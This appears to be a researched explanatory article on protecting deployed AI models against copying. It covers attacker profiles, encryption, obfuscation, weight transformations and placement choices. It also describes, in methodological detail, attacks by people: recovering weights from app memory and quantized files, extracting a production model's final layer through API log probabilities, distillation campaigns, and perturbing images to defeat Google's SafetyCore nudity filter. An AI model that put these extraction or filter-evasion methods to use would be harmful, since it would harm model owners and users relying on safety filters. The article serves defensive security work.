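# Combining technical and legal measures to protect deployed AI models from copying

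## What is at risk once a model runs on someone else's machine

Model protection is the set of technical and legal measures an owner uses to try to stop other people from copying, reusing or imitating a trained AI model. While the model stays on the owner's computers, outsiders can only send it inputs and read its answers. Protection gets harder when the owner ships the model to a phone, a camera, a customer's data centre or a rented server, because somebody else then controls the machine that must read the model to run it. Developing a large language model may cost millions of dollars, and *TZ-LLM* (2025), a paper on protecting such models on phones, lists that investment and the provider's lead over competitors among the things a leak puts at risk.

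### The parts of a deployed model

A model's architecture consists of its layers, which are mathematical operations such as matrix multiplications, and the connections between them. It also includes settings that the developer fixes before training, such as the size of each layer. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they account for most of the training cost. Together with the architecture, they determine what the model computes. Inference code prepares the input (for example, by resizing an image or splitting text into pieces), runs the layers and turns the result into something an application can use. A language model usually also comes with a prompt, which is fixed text that the developer places before the user's words, and with configuration, which includes filters, thresholds and the list of tools the model may call. Prompts and configuration can contain real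 know-how, but they are short, and a competent rival could often write something similar.

Ordinary software reaches the customer as machine code. The compiler has removed the programmer's names and structure, so anyone who wants them has to reconstruct them. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains that a model, by contrast, normally ships as a serialized file, which is a structured record of its layers and their learned numbers. A separate program, the inference engine, reads the file and supplies the machine code for each type of layer. Only a few engines are in wide use, because tuning every layer for every processor is expensive and no company wants to repeat it. Most of these engines are open source, so a thief can learn the file format from the engine's code as easily as the owner's customers can.

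SafetyCore, the subject of that paper, is a Google service for Android that detects nudity in images so that the Messages app can blur them. Guyomard and colleagues searched the files the service had downloaded and found the letters "TFL3" a few bytes into one of them. Those letters mark the format of TensorFlow Lite, a common engine for running models on phones. They learned from the file that the model takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns four scores, and they then built images that defeated the detector. Some owners do not disguise the file's name. Google's Chrome browser by default downloads the language model Gemini Nano to desktop computers as a multi-gigabyte file called weights.bin, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026).

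Models on devices are often quantized, which means that the developer has rounded the weights to small integers to save memory. This can look like a safeguard, since the original numbers are no longer there. It is a weak one. The usual method picks a scale *s* and an offset *z* and stores each weight *w* as

w_q = round(w/s + z),

clipped to the range that the integer type allows. The engine needs *s* and *z* to run the model, so the file contains them, and anyone can compute w ≈ s(w_q − z). With s = 0.02 and z = 0, for example, a weight of 0.137 becomes the integer 7, which converts back to 0.14. Unless clipping occurs, the error never exceeds half of *s*. Guyomard and colleagues rebuilt the SafetyCore weights this way and saw no significant difference between the rebuilt model and the quantized one.

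Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the format a model ships in hinders a thief. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 61 studies of attacks and defences, treats inference-only formats as a real obstacle because they lack what an attacker needs to compute gradients (the quantities that show how to adjust a model or fool it). In the SafetyCore case, an existing conversion tool removed that obstacle. Apple's compiled format seems to resist conversion better, but only partly. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) describes a toolchain that turned 155 of Apple's own compiled models, from a pool of 855 bundles, back into loadable files.

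### Where the model runs

The safest arrangement for the owner is to keep the model on its own servers and let customers use it through an application programming interface (API). Customers send inputs and receive outputs but never receive the model file.

Many owners, however, rent their servers. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the risks of this arrangement, in which the owner controls a virtual machine and its software, while the cloud company owns the physical servers, graphics chips and cables. When the service starts, it copies the weights into the graphics chips' memory, where they stay unencrypted and unchanged for as long as it runs. An attacker might reach them without breaking into the owner's software, either from another tenant's virtual machine, from another tenant's graphics chip on the same high-speed network, or with a probe on the link between processor and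 graphics chip. Common serving software also stores the weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a regular order, so a raw dump of the memory contains enough structure to reconstruct the layers.

Placing the model in a customer's data centre moves the hardware one step further from the developer. Until recently the leading proprietary models were rarely available this way, but in December 2026 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, began to offer Anthropic's Claude models inside customers' buildings. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), the customer supplies the space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that the range includes Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Claude Fable in a few regions. OpenAI's models are joining the same scheme,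 and according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026), the installations keep a management link to AWS's public cloud. For Google's Gemini models, the customer also buys and maintains the hardware, which must be of a type Google has certified, and Google manages the software, which keeps the models inside protected virtual machines, according to Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*.

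Customers want their data kept from the operator, and developers want their model's weights kept from customers. These two protections are easily confused. Amazon promises "Zero Operator Access", meaning that its own staff cannot see the customer's prompts and answers, but this does not address whether the customer can get at the weights. On that, Amazon states that AWS meets security requirements set by Anthropic.

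The user of a phone, car or camera has physical possession of the machine and can often take control of its software. *TZ-LLM* notes that phones are prone to jailbreaking, in which the user removes the manufacturer's restrictions on the operating system. Small computers like these often share one memory between the main processor and the AI accelerator, which increases the risk. The experiments in *Tessera* (2026) recovered every weight of three small networks on an Nvidia Jetson board by reading /dev/mem, a standard Linux interface to physical memory, without exploiting any flaw.

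### Four attacker profiles

"Can someone steal this model?" has no useful answer until one knows what the someone can do. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States offer a workable division. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, sort attackers by access:

- A1, input and query access. The attacker chooses inputs and observes the outputs that the device exposes by design.
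- A2, software control. The attacker controls an application, a driver or the operating system, but not the protected region of the processor, if there is one.
- A3, device capture. The attacker holds the device and can read its storage, connect to its debugging ports, measure its power use or radio emissions, and try in a limited way to make it malfunction.
- A4, laboratory access. The attacker can also open the chip's package and place probes on the circuit.

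The attacker classes are only roughly ordered. Software alone can trigger some hardware faults, so an A2 attacker sometimes has a power expected only of A3, while a person who has stolen a phone does not automatically control the protected region inside it. Oesch and colleagues also want anyone making a security claim to specify the attacker's budget, including the number of queries or measurements, the time and equipment available, and the number of captured devices. They treat theft of the keys that sign software updates and tampering in the supply chain as separate scenarios.

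The profiles were written for small devices, but they also fit servers if read a little loosely. The table applies them to the deployment settings.

| Setting | Who runs the software | Who holds the machine | Access to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's servers, reached by API | Owner | Owner | A1 from every customer |
| Rented cloud | Owner | Cloud company | A1 from users; A3 or A4 from people inside the cloud company; neighbouring tenants |
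| Customer's data centre | Owner or its cloud partner | Customer | A1, A3 and A4 from the customer; A2 if the customer gains administrator rights |
| Phone or other device | Largely the user | User | A1 to A4 |

A privileged attacker controls the operating system, the administrator account or the physical machine. This category includes A3, A4 and the stronger forms of A2. A1 has only black-box access, which means it can send inputs and observe outputs but do nothing else. White-box access means being able to read the weights. A privileged attacker has this from the start if the owner left the model file unprotected, and otherwise must first get past the protection.

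### Three kinds of loss

Oesch and colleagues distinguish three outcomes that people call "stealing a model." A measure that prevents one of them may do nothing to prevent the others.

An attacker may copy the model file and run it elsewhere without understanding how the model works. If the file is in a standard format, the attacker can move it to another machine and open it in the same engine. The owner then loses licence fees, a direct loss for the manufacturers who, according to *Tessera*, increasingly license models per device or per use. Binding the model to one device's hardware is meant to prevent this, because the copy does not work properly on any other device.

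Recovering usable weights is worse, because the attacker then has the plain numbers and knows which layer each belongs to. They can retrain the model for a new purpose, remove any licence check around it or sell access to it. Jain and colleagues describe the marginal cost of reusing or serving a stolen model as negligible. The weights also help an attacker target other people's copies. Guyomard and colleagues needed them to compute the small changes to an image that would fool SafetyCore, and an attack developed on one phone tends to work on every phone that runs the same model.

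The attacker can also build a surrogate model without using the original's file. A surrogate performs about as well as the original, whether or not its weights are the same. The attacker usually sends the original many inputs, records its answers and trains a new model on the pairs. This needs only A1 access, so it remains possible even when the owner keeps the weights on its own premises. A surrogate is seldom a perfect replacement, and the queries cost money and may be noticed. But for a narrow task, such as sorting images into four categories, an approximate copy may be all a competitor wants.

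An attacker who copies an encrypted model file cannot use it without the key or the device that holds the key. But the owner cannot get the file back, and if the key later leaks, the attacker will have a working model. If the weights are unencrypted, the owner loses control of them as soon as they are copied. Oesch and colleagues point out that revoking a device cuts off its future updates and keys but does not affect what someone has already extracted.

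### The measures, and the risk they leave

Encryption at rest, which encrypts the model file in storage, protects against someone who only copies the disk. But the machine must decrypt the model to run it, and Guyomard and colleagues describe how an attacker with privileged access can attach a monitoring tool to the engine's loading function and copy the decrypted model as it loads. Most other technical measures try to deal with this exposure and what follows it.

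Some technical measures change the code. Obfuscation rewrites a model or its program so that it computes the same results but is harder to understand or reuse. Model compilation translates the readable model file into machine code for a particular processor, which removes the structure that standard engines rely on.

Runtime measures act while the model is in use. The program can check for a valid licence, look for signs of tampering, limit the number of queries or stop working when the owner withdraws permission. Owners may also hide a watermark in the model to show where it came from, or a different fingerprint for each customer so that they can trace a leaked copy.

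Hardware measures rely on the trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor designed so that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter its memory. Confidential computing extends the idea to whole workloads on processors and graphics chips. Researchers have broken some TEEs with physical and software-triggered attacks. Jain and colleagues note that current graphics chips restrict access to the model weights in their memory but do not encrypt them there.

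A TEE is most useful to a model's owner when combined with attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what software it is running. The device sends the statement to the owner's server, which checks the signature and compares the reported software with an approved list. The server sends the model's decryption key, a step known as key release, only if both checks pass. The statement shows only what the machine had loaded when it signed, so it cannot guarantee how the machine will behave an hour later.

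Copyright and trade secret law may give the owner a claim against someone who takes the model, and licence terms can forbid customers from extracting it or training a rival model on its outputs. These measures make copying riskier for anyone the owner can identify and take to court, which is one reason to fingerprint a model. They do not make copying technically harder.

NIST, the US standards institute, defines *residual risk* in its glossary as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". A model owner can usefully treat this as an expected loss, which is the likelihood of each kind of theft with all the chosen protections in place, weighted by the loss it would cause. A phone app that keeps its decryption key in a TEE may have greatly reduced the risk from an A2 attacker but left the risk from querying unchanged. A single figure for "the model" can hide that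 difference, so an estimate should specify the attacker and the kind of loss it covers.

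## Choosing where the model runs and what must stay secret

The choice of where a model runs comes before the other protective measures because it determines who could gain access to the weights. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a list of security controls from the American research institute RAND, advises owners to store weights on secure servers and not on local devices. Owners cannot follow that advice for many products. A translation app has to work on a plane, and some hospitals will not send scans out of the building.

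### Four placements

| Placement | What an outsider can reach | Network delay | Who pays for computing | Works offline | Customer's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API only | Answers | One trip per request | Owner | No | Goes to the owner |
| Split between device and owner's server | The shipped part, plus answers | One trip or many | Both | Partly, at best | Some goes to the owner |
| Customer's data centre | The machines, and the weights if their protection fails | Small | Mostly the customer | Sometimes | Stays in the building |
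| Device | Everything shipped | None | User | Yes | Stays on the device |

Offering the model only through an API gives its owner the most control. The owner can correct the model, watch how customers use it and cut off anyone it distrusts. But the owner also pays to compute every answer and must receive the customer's data to produce one.

Running the whole model on the device reverses nearly all of this. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on phone-based AI, lists better privacy, shorter delays and offline use as advantages of local models. The owner also pays nothing for computing when a user asks a question, which can be the deciding factor for a free app with millions of users. But the model has to fit on the phone, where an attacker can get at all of it.

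Running the model in a customer's data centre suits organisations that insist on keeping their data in-house and can afford the servers. The model's owner then relies on protected hardware and key release to keep the weights unreadable. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out who controls what in such an installation. The owner decides which software may receive the key. The customer decides what data goes in and where the answers and logs go, but never receives unencrypted weights. Whoever operates the machines can switch them off or block the network, but should be unable to read the weights, even in memory. NVIDIA does not claim protection against physical attacks, a compromised key administrator or side channels (leaks through timing, power use and similar traces). The lack of protection against physical attacks is a problem here because the customer can be alone with the machine for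 as long as it likes.

In a split, the owner ships most of the program and keeps a vital part on its server. This works poorly when the vital part is a set of layers in a language model. The model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token has to pass through every layer before the next can begin. If the last layers are on the server and a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the network adds 25 seconds to a 500-token answer. With API-only service, the whole model runs on the server, so the user waits for the network about once. A split also requires the customer's device to send the server intermediate numbers, which may let the owner reconstruct much of what the customer typed.

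Splits make more sense for models that run once per input, such as image classifiers. They also work when the owner keeps something other than layers off the device, for example a private database that the model queries or a larger model that handles only the hard requests. An attacker can still copy whatever is on the device, so a split helps only if that part is of little use alone.

### Listing the secrets

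Much of a model may already be public, yet owners tend to protect it as a single object. Huang and colleagues describe how a model package for a phone can include the model's vocabulary and the labels it assigns, as well as its weights and structure. A list of labels may reveal nothing sensitive, or it may show a competitor which product faults a manufacturer worries about.

For a model trained from scratch, the main secret is the full set of weights. The architecture and training method may be secret too, but the training code and data can stay on the owner's premises under all four placements.

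A developer that fine-tunes a public model (trains it further on its own examples) has a smaller secret. It starts from known weights W₀ and ends with

W = W₀ + ΔW.

Anyone can download W₀, so the secret is ΔW and the data that produced it. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which builds ΔW for each layer as the product of two thin matrices. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 16, these two secret matrices hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% of the about 16.8 million in the layer itself.

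When a model is fine-tuned from a public base model, encrypting the entire file mostly hides weights that anyone can download, and a thief who knows the base model can use it to undo some kinds of partial protection. A rival with the fine-tuning data could fine-tune a newer base model and get something better than the stolen copy. For many companies that data is the most valuable thing to protect, and it never needs to ship with the model.

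A useful inventory lists weights, fine-tuning changes, training data, labels, prompts, inference code and keys separately. For each item, it records who already has it, what a rival would pay to rebuild it and whether the owner can replace it after a leak. Replacing a key takes minutes and replacing a prompt takes perhaps an afternoon, but leaked weights stay useful to the thief even after the owner has trained a successor.

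### Recovering a layer through the API

An owner that keeps every item on the list in-house still sells the model's answers to anyone with an account. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that answers from commercial models could reveal actual weights.

The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of *h* numbers, the hidden state, by a matrix **W** to get one score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. The lists of scores therefore lie in a space of at most *h* dimensions, even though *l* is much larger than *h* (32,000 against 4,096 in a small Llama model). An attacker who collects more than *h* complete lists from different prompts can find *h* by counting the independent directions among them. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, then recovers **W** from the same lists, up to multiplication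 by an unknown *h* by *h* matrix.

No commercial API returned a complete list of token scores. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let the user add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a fixed reference token. They calculated the difference between each token's log probability and the reference token's, corrected for the bias they had added, and repeated this for the whole vocabulary.

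Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of OpenAI's small ada model for $4 in queries and that of babbage for $12. For one version of gpt-3.5-turbo, they found the hidden size for $200 and estimated that extracting the layer would cost $2,000, but they did not extract it, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The researchers saw no obvious way to extract more than one layer, and no immediate practical use for the one they had.

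Their paper also describes an earlier attack, from 2021, on models that add a private final layer to a public base. These models are easier to attack because the attacker can run the public base and see what goes into the private layer. An owner who has fine-tuned only the last layer of a public model should not return raw scores.

### Distillation

Copying a model through queries usually means training a surrogate model on its outputs, which is called distillation, rather than recovering its weights. Companies also routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

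An outsider may not need many of a model's answers to copy its abilities. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model.

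Commercial campaigns are far larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

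On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless the next day. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too.

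The harder dispute is over how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' development, not a supplement. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The advisory's evidence is mostly about volume, and some of its dates are imprecise. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and dates that activity to before mid-2025, but both American models came out later. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the public disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. Measuring that role would require training the same model with and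 without the American outputs.

An owner deciding how to sell access does not need to settle that question. Even if the more modest claim is right, distillation was useful enough to justify running thousands of fake accounts.

### What the countermeasures achieve

Rate limits cap how much one account can collect. The campaigns Anthropic described averaged about 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary paying customer could easily reach. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed its distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. A limit is more useful against a small competitor with one or two accounts and no access to such a network.

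Account checks make each false account more expensive. Anthropic has tightened verification for the educational, security-research and start-up accounts that distillers exploited most, though it gives no figure for the effect. Records also help identify distillers afterwards. Anthropic used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers there.

Automatic detectors flag queries that differ from normal traffic. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors on batches of 50 queries. Two flagged every batch from an attack that writes its queries from templates and follow-ups. When an attack drew its queries from a pool of mostly real user requests, one of those two flagged no batches and the other flagged 5%. The third detector caught almost nothing and wrongly flagged one of only four batches of honest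 traffic.

Providers have also limited what users can see and control. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that few deployed models still return log probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic show summaries instead of the model's full reasoning, and Anthropic's models since Claude Opus 4.6 no longer let the user write the first words of the answer.

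Hiding a model's reasoning makes some of its abilities harder to copy. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a small model on a larger one's outputs. Removing the reasoning from those outputs cut the small model's score on a mathematics test from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not reduce its programming ability. Attackers can also replace the hidden reasoning. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, and *TraceForge* (2026) describes a method for training a student model on a frontier model's answers with substitute reasoning generated in the style of the student's own model family.

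A more ambitious defence alters the model's answers so that they remain useful to readers but are less useful for training a copy. Antidistillation sampling, the best-studied version, steers the model towards tokens that should degrade any model trained on them. It also gives honest users less accurate answers. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, antidistillation sampling lowered a copy's performance by 37.88% and the served model's own accuracy by more than 19%.

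Libon and colleagues then recovered most of the loss with little effort. Deleting the repetitive passages that the method leaves in its outputs improved the surrogate considerably and required no extra queries. At the three weakest settings they tested, sending twice as many queries and asking again after wrong answers brought the surrogate almost back to its normal performance. Where the API let them start every answer with the word "First", it gained about five more percentage points. Honest users also have to ask again when an answer is wrong, so a provider can hardly forbid the extra queries.

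Other versions look better in their own tests. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports cutting surrogates' accuracy by up to 61.3%. When Liu and colleagues benchmarked the same method, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for each of three attacks. Their test was milder, with 1,000 queries on mostly general topics. In a related test, the surrogate's accuracy hardly changed between 100 and 10,000 queries, which suggests that most of its score came from earlier training and that the method could therefore do little to lower it. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a method that requires few resources and still works after simple paraphrasing, and adds that research has largely neglected attackers who adapt.

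The three US agencies recommend altering answers only for suspected distillers. Most customers would still get unaltered answers, but this approach depends on detecting distillers, and the detectors in the benchmark missed nearly all of the distillers' ordinary-looking queries.

Proving afterwards that a model is a copy is no easier. Liu and colleagues tested a method that compares two models' answers to a set of probe questions. It gave its highest score to an unrelated model, above all three real copies.

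### A decision procedure

1. Write the inventory and cross out everything a rival can download or rebuild cheaply. If little remains, spend the money on improving the product.
2. Establish what the customer needs: service without a connection, a delay shorter than the network allows, or data that stays in the building. If none of these applies, choose API-only service.
3. If privacy is the only obstacle, ask whether protected hardware on a server would satisfy the customer. If the data must stay in the building, use the customer's data centre with key release, and decide whether this customer would attempt a physical attack.
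4. If the customer needs offline use or a short delay, look for a smaller model that does the routine work, and keep the expensive model or the private data on the server.
5. If the valuable weights must ship, assume that a privileged attacker will eventually read them. Go ahead only if the business would survive that, and use the technical and legal measures to delay it.
6. For every placement, price a surrogate. At one cent an answer, 100,000 answers cost $1,000. If that is far below the cost of building a rival honestly, verify accounts before granting large volumes, return no scores or reasoning that customers do not use, and look for patterns across accounts.

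A company that sells cameras for inspecting welds, for example, might fine-tune a public vision model on 200,000 photographs hand-labelled by its engineers. The full model has to run in the camera because the production line cannot wait for a network response and a smaller model misses too many faults. The photographs would be the hardest thing for a rival to replace, and they can stay at the office. Rate limits would achieve little, since any buyer can point the camera at welds and record the results at no charge per query. The company can reasonably ship the model, protect the fine-tuned weights for as long as it can, and plan to earn its money from new versions trained on photographs that a rival does not have.

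## Obfuscating and compiling the model

When an owner has to ship its model's weights, as the maker of the weld camera does, software measures are usually the first protection it can add. They need no special hardware, so they also work on old devices. The owner can encrypt the model file, disguise its contents, change the weights themselves, or compile the whole model into a program. All of these make the model harder to read in storage, but they differ in how much they hide once it runs.

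### Encryption at rest

Encrypting the model file hides its format marker, layer names and weights, but only until the app decrypts it for the inference engine. The weights then sit in memory unencrypted, because a processor cannot run normal inference on encrypted weights. Homomorphic encryption avoids this exposure by computing directly on encrypted numbers. However, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* that it is several orders of magnitude more computationally demanding than normal inference.

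The key also has to reach the device. If the developer writes it into the app's code, a patient attacker can find it there. A phone's hardware key store is safer because it can use a key without revealing it, but the decrypted model still ends up in ordinary memory. Some developers download the model straight into memory each time the app starts instead of storing it on disk. Guyomard and colleagues point out that this stops an attacker who searches the phone's storage but not one who watches the engine load the model.

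In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues made the first large study of how well apps protect their models. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and searched each one for machine-learning code and model files. To decide whether a file was encrypted, they measured its entropy, or how unpredictable its bytes are, on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted files have entropy very close to 8, while ordinary model files mostly fell between 3.5 and 7.5. They found 1,468 apps that ran models on the phone, and 602 of them (41%) did not encrypt their models.

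Sun and colleagues then ran apps with encrypted models on a phone they controlled and looked for the decrypted copy in memory. They recovered models from 66% of the apps, apparently meaning those they ran rather than all apps with encrypted models. Some of the owners had encrypted the model several times or had also encrypted the program code. The researchers extracted 18 different models, which appeared in 347 apps, or 43% of those with protected models, because many developers license the same face or document recognition software from a few suppliers.

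These figures are old, and the share of unprotected apps may have changed considerably since. They were a lower bound even then, because Sun and colleagues used simple tools to imitate a moderately skilled attacker.

Huang and colleagues describe a later tool, DeMistify, that reuses a model without needing to read it. The tool traces the parts of an app that prepare the input and call the model, then reuses them together. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that this worked for 1,250 of 1,511 apps (82.73%). A thief who only wants the model's answers in another product can leave the file encrypted and let the app's own code decrypt it. Disguising the layers does not prevent this reuse either, which is why Sun and colleagues did not count obfuscation as protection.

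SafetyCore, Google's nudity detector, stores its model in an unencrypted file, so an attacker can use the weights to fool it. Guyomard and colleagues, who work at the French AI-security company Skyld AI, needed fewer than 30 lines of code to compute barely visible changes to an image from the weights. They altered three harmless pictures this way and sent them to an Android phone, where Google Messages blurred all three. The same method would let explicit pictures through. The researchers also tried to reconstruct the kind of images Google had trained the model on, but failed.

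### Disguising the contents of the file

Obfuscation is meant to leave an attacker with little readable information even after decrypting the model. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) combines five obfuscation techniques in a tool for TensorFlow Lite models. A toy model with two layers illustrates each one. The first layer computes u = ReLU(3x + 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the second computes y = 4u.

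The original file labels each layer with its type, so anyone who sees "Conv2D" knows that the layer is an image filter. Renaming replaces these labels with random strings, and even layers of the same type get different names. The toy's layers might become "Tozwyu" and "Rwicza". The standard engine has no code for layers with these names, so the tool copies the engine's code for the original type, puts the new name on the copy and rebuilds the engine, which the developer ships with the app. In the ten models that Zhou and colleagues tested, 510 layers shared 50 labels before renaming and had 510 different labels afterwards.

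Renaming leaves the numbers 3, 1 and 4 in the file. The second technique, parameter encapsulation, moves them into the engine's code. Tozwyu becomes a function that turns x into u, with the 3 and the 1 somewhere in its machine code. The file now records only that Tozwyu receives x and passes its result to Rwicza. In the tests, the model files shrank to a few kilobytes, but the engine grew by more than the files had lost.

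An attacker can still learn something from the size of each layer's output. If a network's layers produce four, two and one numbers, the attacker could look for a public model with the same sizes. To hide the real sizes, the tool can write random ones into the file, or list four as the size for every layer. The rebuilt engine ignores these entries and uses the true sizes in its own code.

The last two techniques add false connections. A shortcut adds an extra input to a layer's entry, so Rwicza might seem to use both u and the original x. A dummy layer, say "Ypxumu", appears to take a result from one layer and feed it into another. The engine gives the dummy an output of a plausible size but never uses it. Neither technique changes the model's answers.

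Zhou and colleagues compared each model's network diagram before and after disguising it, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the two match. Adding 20 shortcuts and 20 dummy layers lowered the average score to 0.74, and adding 30 of each lowered it to 0.67. Large networks were harder to disguise. For example, MiDaS, a model that estimates distances in photographs, still scored 0.92 at the highest setting. Existing tools for converting or parsing model files failed on all ten disguised models.

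### Reading the model as it runs

All five techniques remove or falsify information in the file and put the correct information in the engine. An attacker who runs the app can therefore ignore the file and watch the engine. A year after publishing ModelObfuscator, members of the same group built an attack on it called DLModelExplorer, which they describe in *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

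The engine uses a layer's name, random or not, to find the code that runs it, so the attack can follow the name to the right function and record the weights when the engine assembles them for use. To find the dummy layers, the attack makes one layer at a time pass its input through unchanged. If the model's answer stays the same, that layer is a dummy. The attack then works out what the remaining layers do from the sizes of their inputs, outputs and weights, or by testing known operations until one gives the same result.

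On the ten disguised models, DLModelExplorer extracted 98.76% of the weights, distinguished real layers from dummies with 99.89% accuracy and correctly identified 98.39% of the layer types. It took 5 to 20 minutes per model.

Some tools require the app to supply a secret value when it runs the model. Huawei's MindSpore, another engine, has an option that makes the model follow the correct path through its layers only if it receives the right value. The app has to contain that value, so an attacker can copy it from the app's code. A model can withstand an attack like DLModelExplorer only if the numbers in memory differ from the originals.

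### Changing the weights without changing the answers

Many different sets of weights give the same neural network function. Oesch and colleagues describe a transformation that exploits this for a ReLU layer followed by an ordinary linear layer:

h = ReLU(Wx + b), z = Vh + c.

Here x is the input, h the output of the hidden neurons and z the final result. The owner chooses a permutation matrix P, which reorders the neurons, and a diagonal matrix D of positive numbers, which multiplies each neuron's output by its own factor. The new weights are

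W' = DPW, b' = DPb, V' = VPᵀD⁻¹,

and c stays as it was.

Take two neurons with these values:

- W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), and b = (1, 0).
- V = (2, 5) and c = 1.

For the input x = (1, 1), the first neuron gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and the second gives 3 − 1 + 0 = 2. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and h = (4, 2). The result is 2 × 4 + 5 × 2 + 1 = 19.

Now let P swap the two neurons, and let D multiply the new first neuron by 5 and the new second one by 0.5. This gives:

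- W' has the rows (15, −5) and (0.5, 1), and b' = (0, 0.5).
- V' = (5/5, 2/0.5) = (1, 4).

The same input now produces h' = (10, 2), and the result is 1 × 10 + 4 × 2 + 1 = 19. This is the same result as before, even though every entry in W and V has changed.

The transformation also works for negative values. With x = (−1, 1), the original neurons give 2 and −4. ReLU turns the −4 into 0, and the result is 2 × 2 + 0 + 1 = 5. The transformed neurons give −20 and 1. ReLU turns the −20 into 0, and the result is also 0 + 4 × 1 + 1 = 5.

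The reason is that ReLU(du) = d·ReLU(u) for any positive d, so scaling before ReLU has the same effect as scaling after it. Reordering passes through as well, because ReLU treats each neuron separately. The hidden output is therefore h' = DPh, and the next layer cancels the change:

V'h' = VPᵀD⁻¹DPh = VPᵀPh = Vh.

Oesch and colleagues propose this mainly against attackers who measure a chip's power use or radio emissions. These attackers average many measurements of the same calculation, which is harder if the device switches to a new P and D each time it starts, or even for every input. A 2024 patent application already describes this use. It is an open question whether it makes attacks harder than existing countermeasures already do.

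The transformation works only under narrow conditions. It fails for GELU and sigmoid, two other common functions, because their outputs do not scale in proportion to their inputs, and for ReLU6, which caps its output at 6. In quantized models, rounding and overflow can break the exact match. Where a network adds the outputs of two branches, the owner must transform both consistently. A device that keeps changing its weights also cannot check them against one stored hash, a short code used to detect tampering.

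The transformed weights also preserve the direction of the original rows. The row (15, −5), for example, is five times (3, −1), so both point in the same direction. If the owner fine-tuned a public model, an attacker can match the rows by comparing their directions with those of the public weights. Researchers have exploited this weakness in schemes that combine scaling with a TEE. An attacker who copies both transformed layers doesn't need to match the rows, because the two layers together already compute the right answers.

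### Coupling distant layers

DynaMO, the defence that Zhou, Chen and colleagues built against their own attack, uses simpler scaling but spreads it across the network. It multiplies the weights of one layer by a random number *a* between 0 and 1 and divides the weights of a later layer by the same number. In the toy model, a = 0.5 turns the first layer into ReLU(1.5x + 0.5) and the second into y = 8u. For x = 1, the intermediate value falls from 4 to 2, but the output is still 16.

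The two layers need not be adjacent. DynaMO chooses pairs at random and can change the same layer several times. It also works with ReLU6, by adding an extra layer that divides by *a* and applies ReLU6 again. For example, if a layer's true output is 8, ReLU6 should cut it to 6. With *a* = 0.5, the scaled output is 4, which ReLU6 leaves unchanged. The extra layer divides this by 0.5 to get 8, then cuts it to 6.

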